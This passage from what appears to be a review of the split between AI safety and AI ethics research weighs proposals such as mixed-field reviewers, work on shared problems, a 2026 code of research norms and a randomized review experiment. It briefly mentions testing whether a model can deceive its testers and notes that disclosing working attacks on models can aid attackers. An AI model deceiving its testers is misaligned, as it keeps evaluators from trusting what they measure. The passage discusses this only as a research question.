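They also recommend joint conference tracks, reviewers from both fields, and doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. Using reviewers from both fields seems the most promising, because a reviewer can point out a missing reference or a misused legal term before publication. Compulsory co-authorship is harder to judge because it would automatically lower homophily, the measure that revealed the divide, so homophily could no longer show whether anything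 had improved.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that the fields work on shared problems instead of trying to build shared communities. They think the largest opportunity is a joint account of what evaluations can establish. Another is the behaviour of many AI systems acting together, which is a subject in only six of the 163 papers that engage with the other field. Focusing on shared problems fits the evidence better, because the best-documented harms come from particular problems and not from a general lack of contact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also suggest joint doctoral programmes as a possibility, which would address differences in training but take years to have an effect.

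Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. Experiments can test whether a model can deceive its testers, but how much to spend on that problem instead of on discrimination also depends on values. The distinction is simple to adopt, but it is less useful for risks that nobody can yet test, where people's values easily influence their estimates.

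*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct to address weak review. Researchers would have to make their claims verifiable, share their research materials and disclose how they had attacked a model to test it, so that outsiders could challenge the results. The code would help only if outsiders did so, and disclosing a working attack can also help attackers.

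A conference could test mixed review with little extra work by adding a reviewer from the other field to a random half of its papers on shared subjects, such as auditing or human values. It could then compare the references and corrections in the final versions of the two halves. Random assignment would keep authors who already read both literatures from skewing the comparison.
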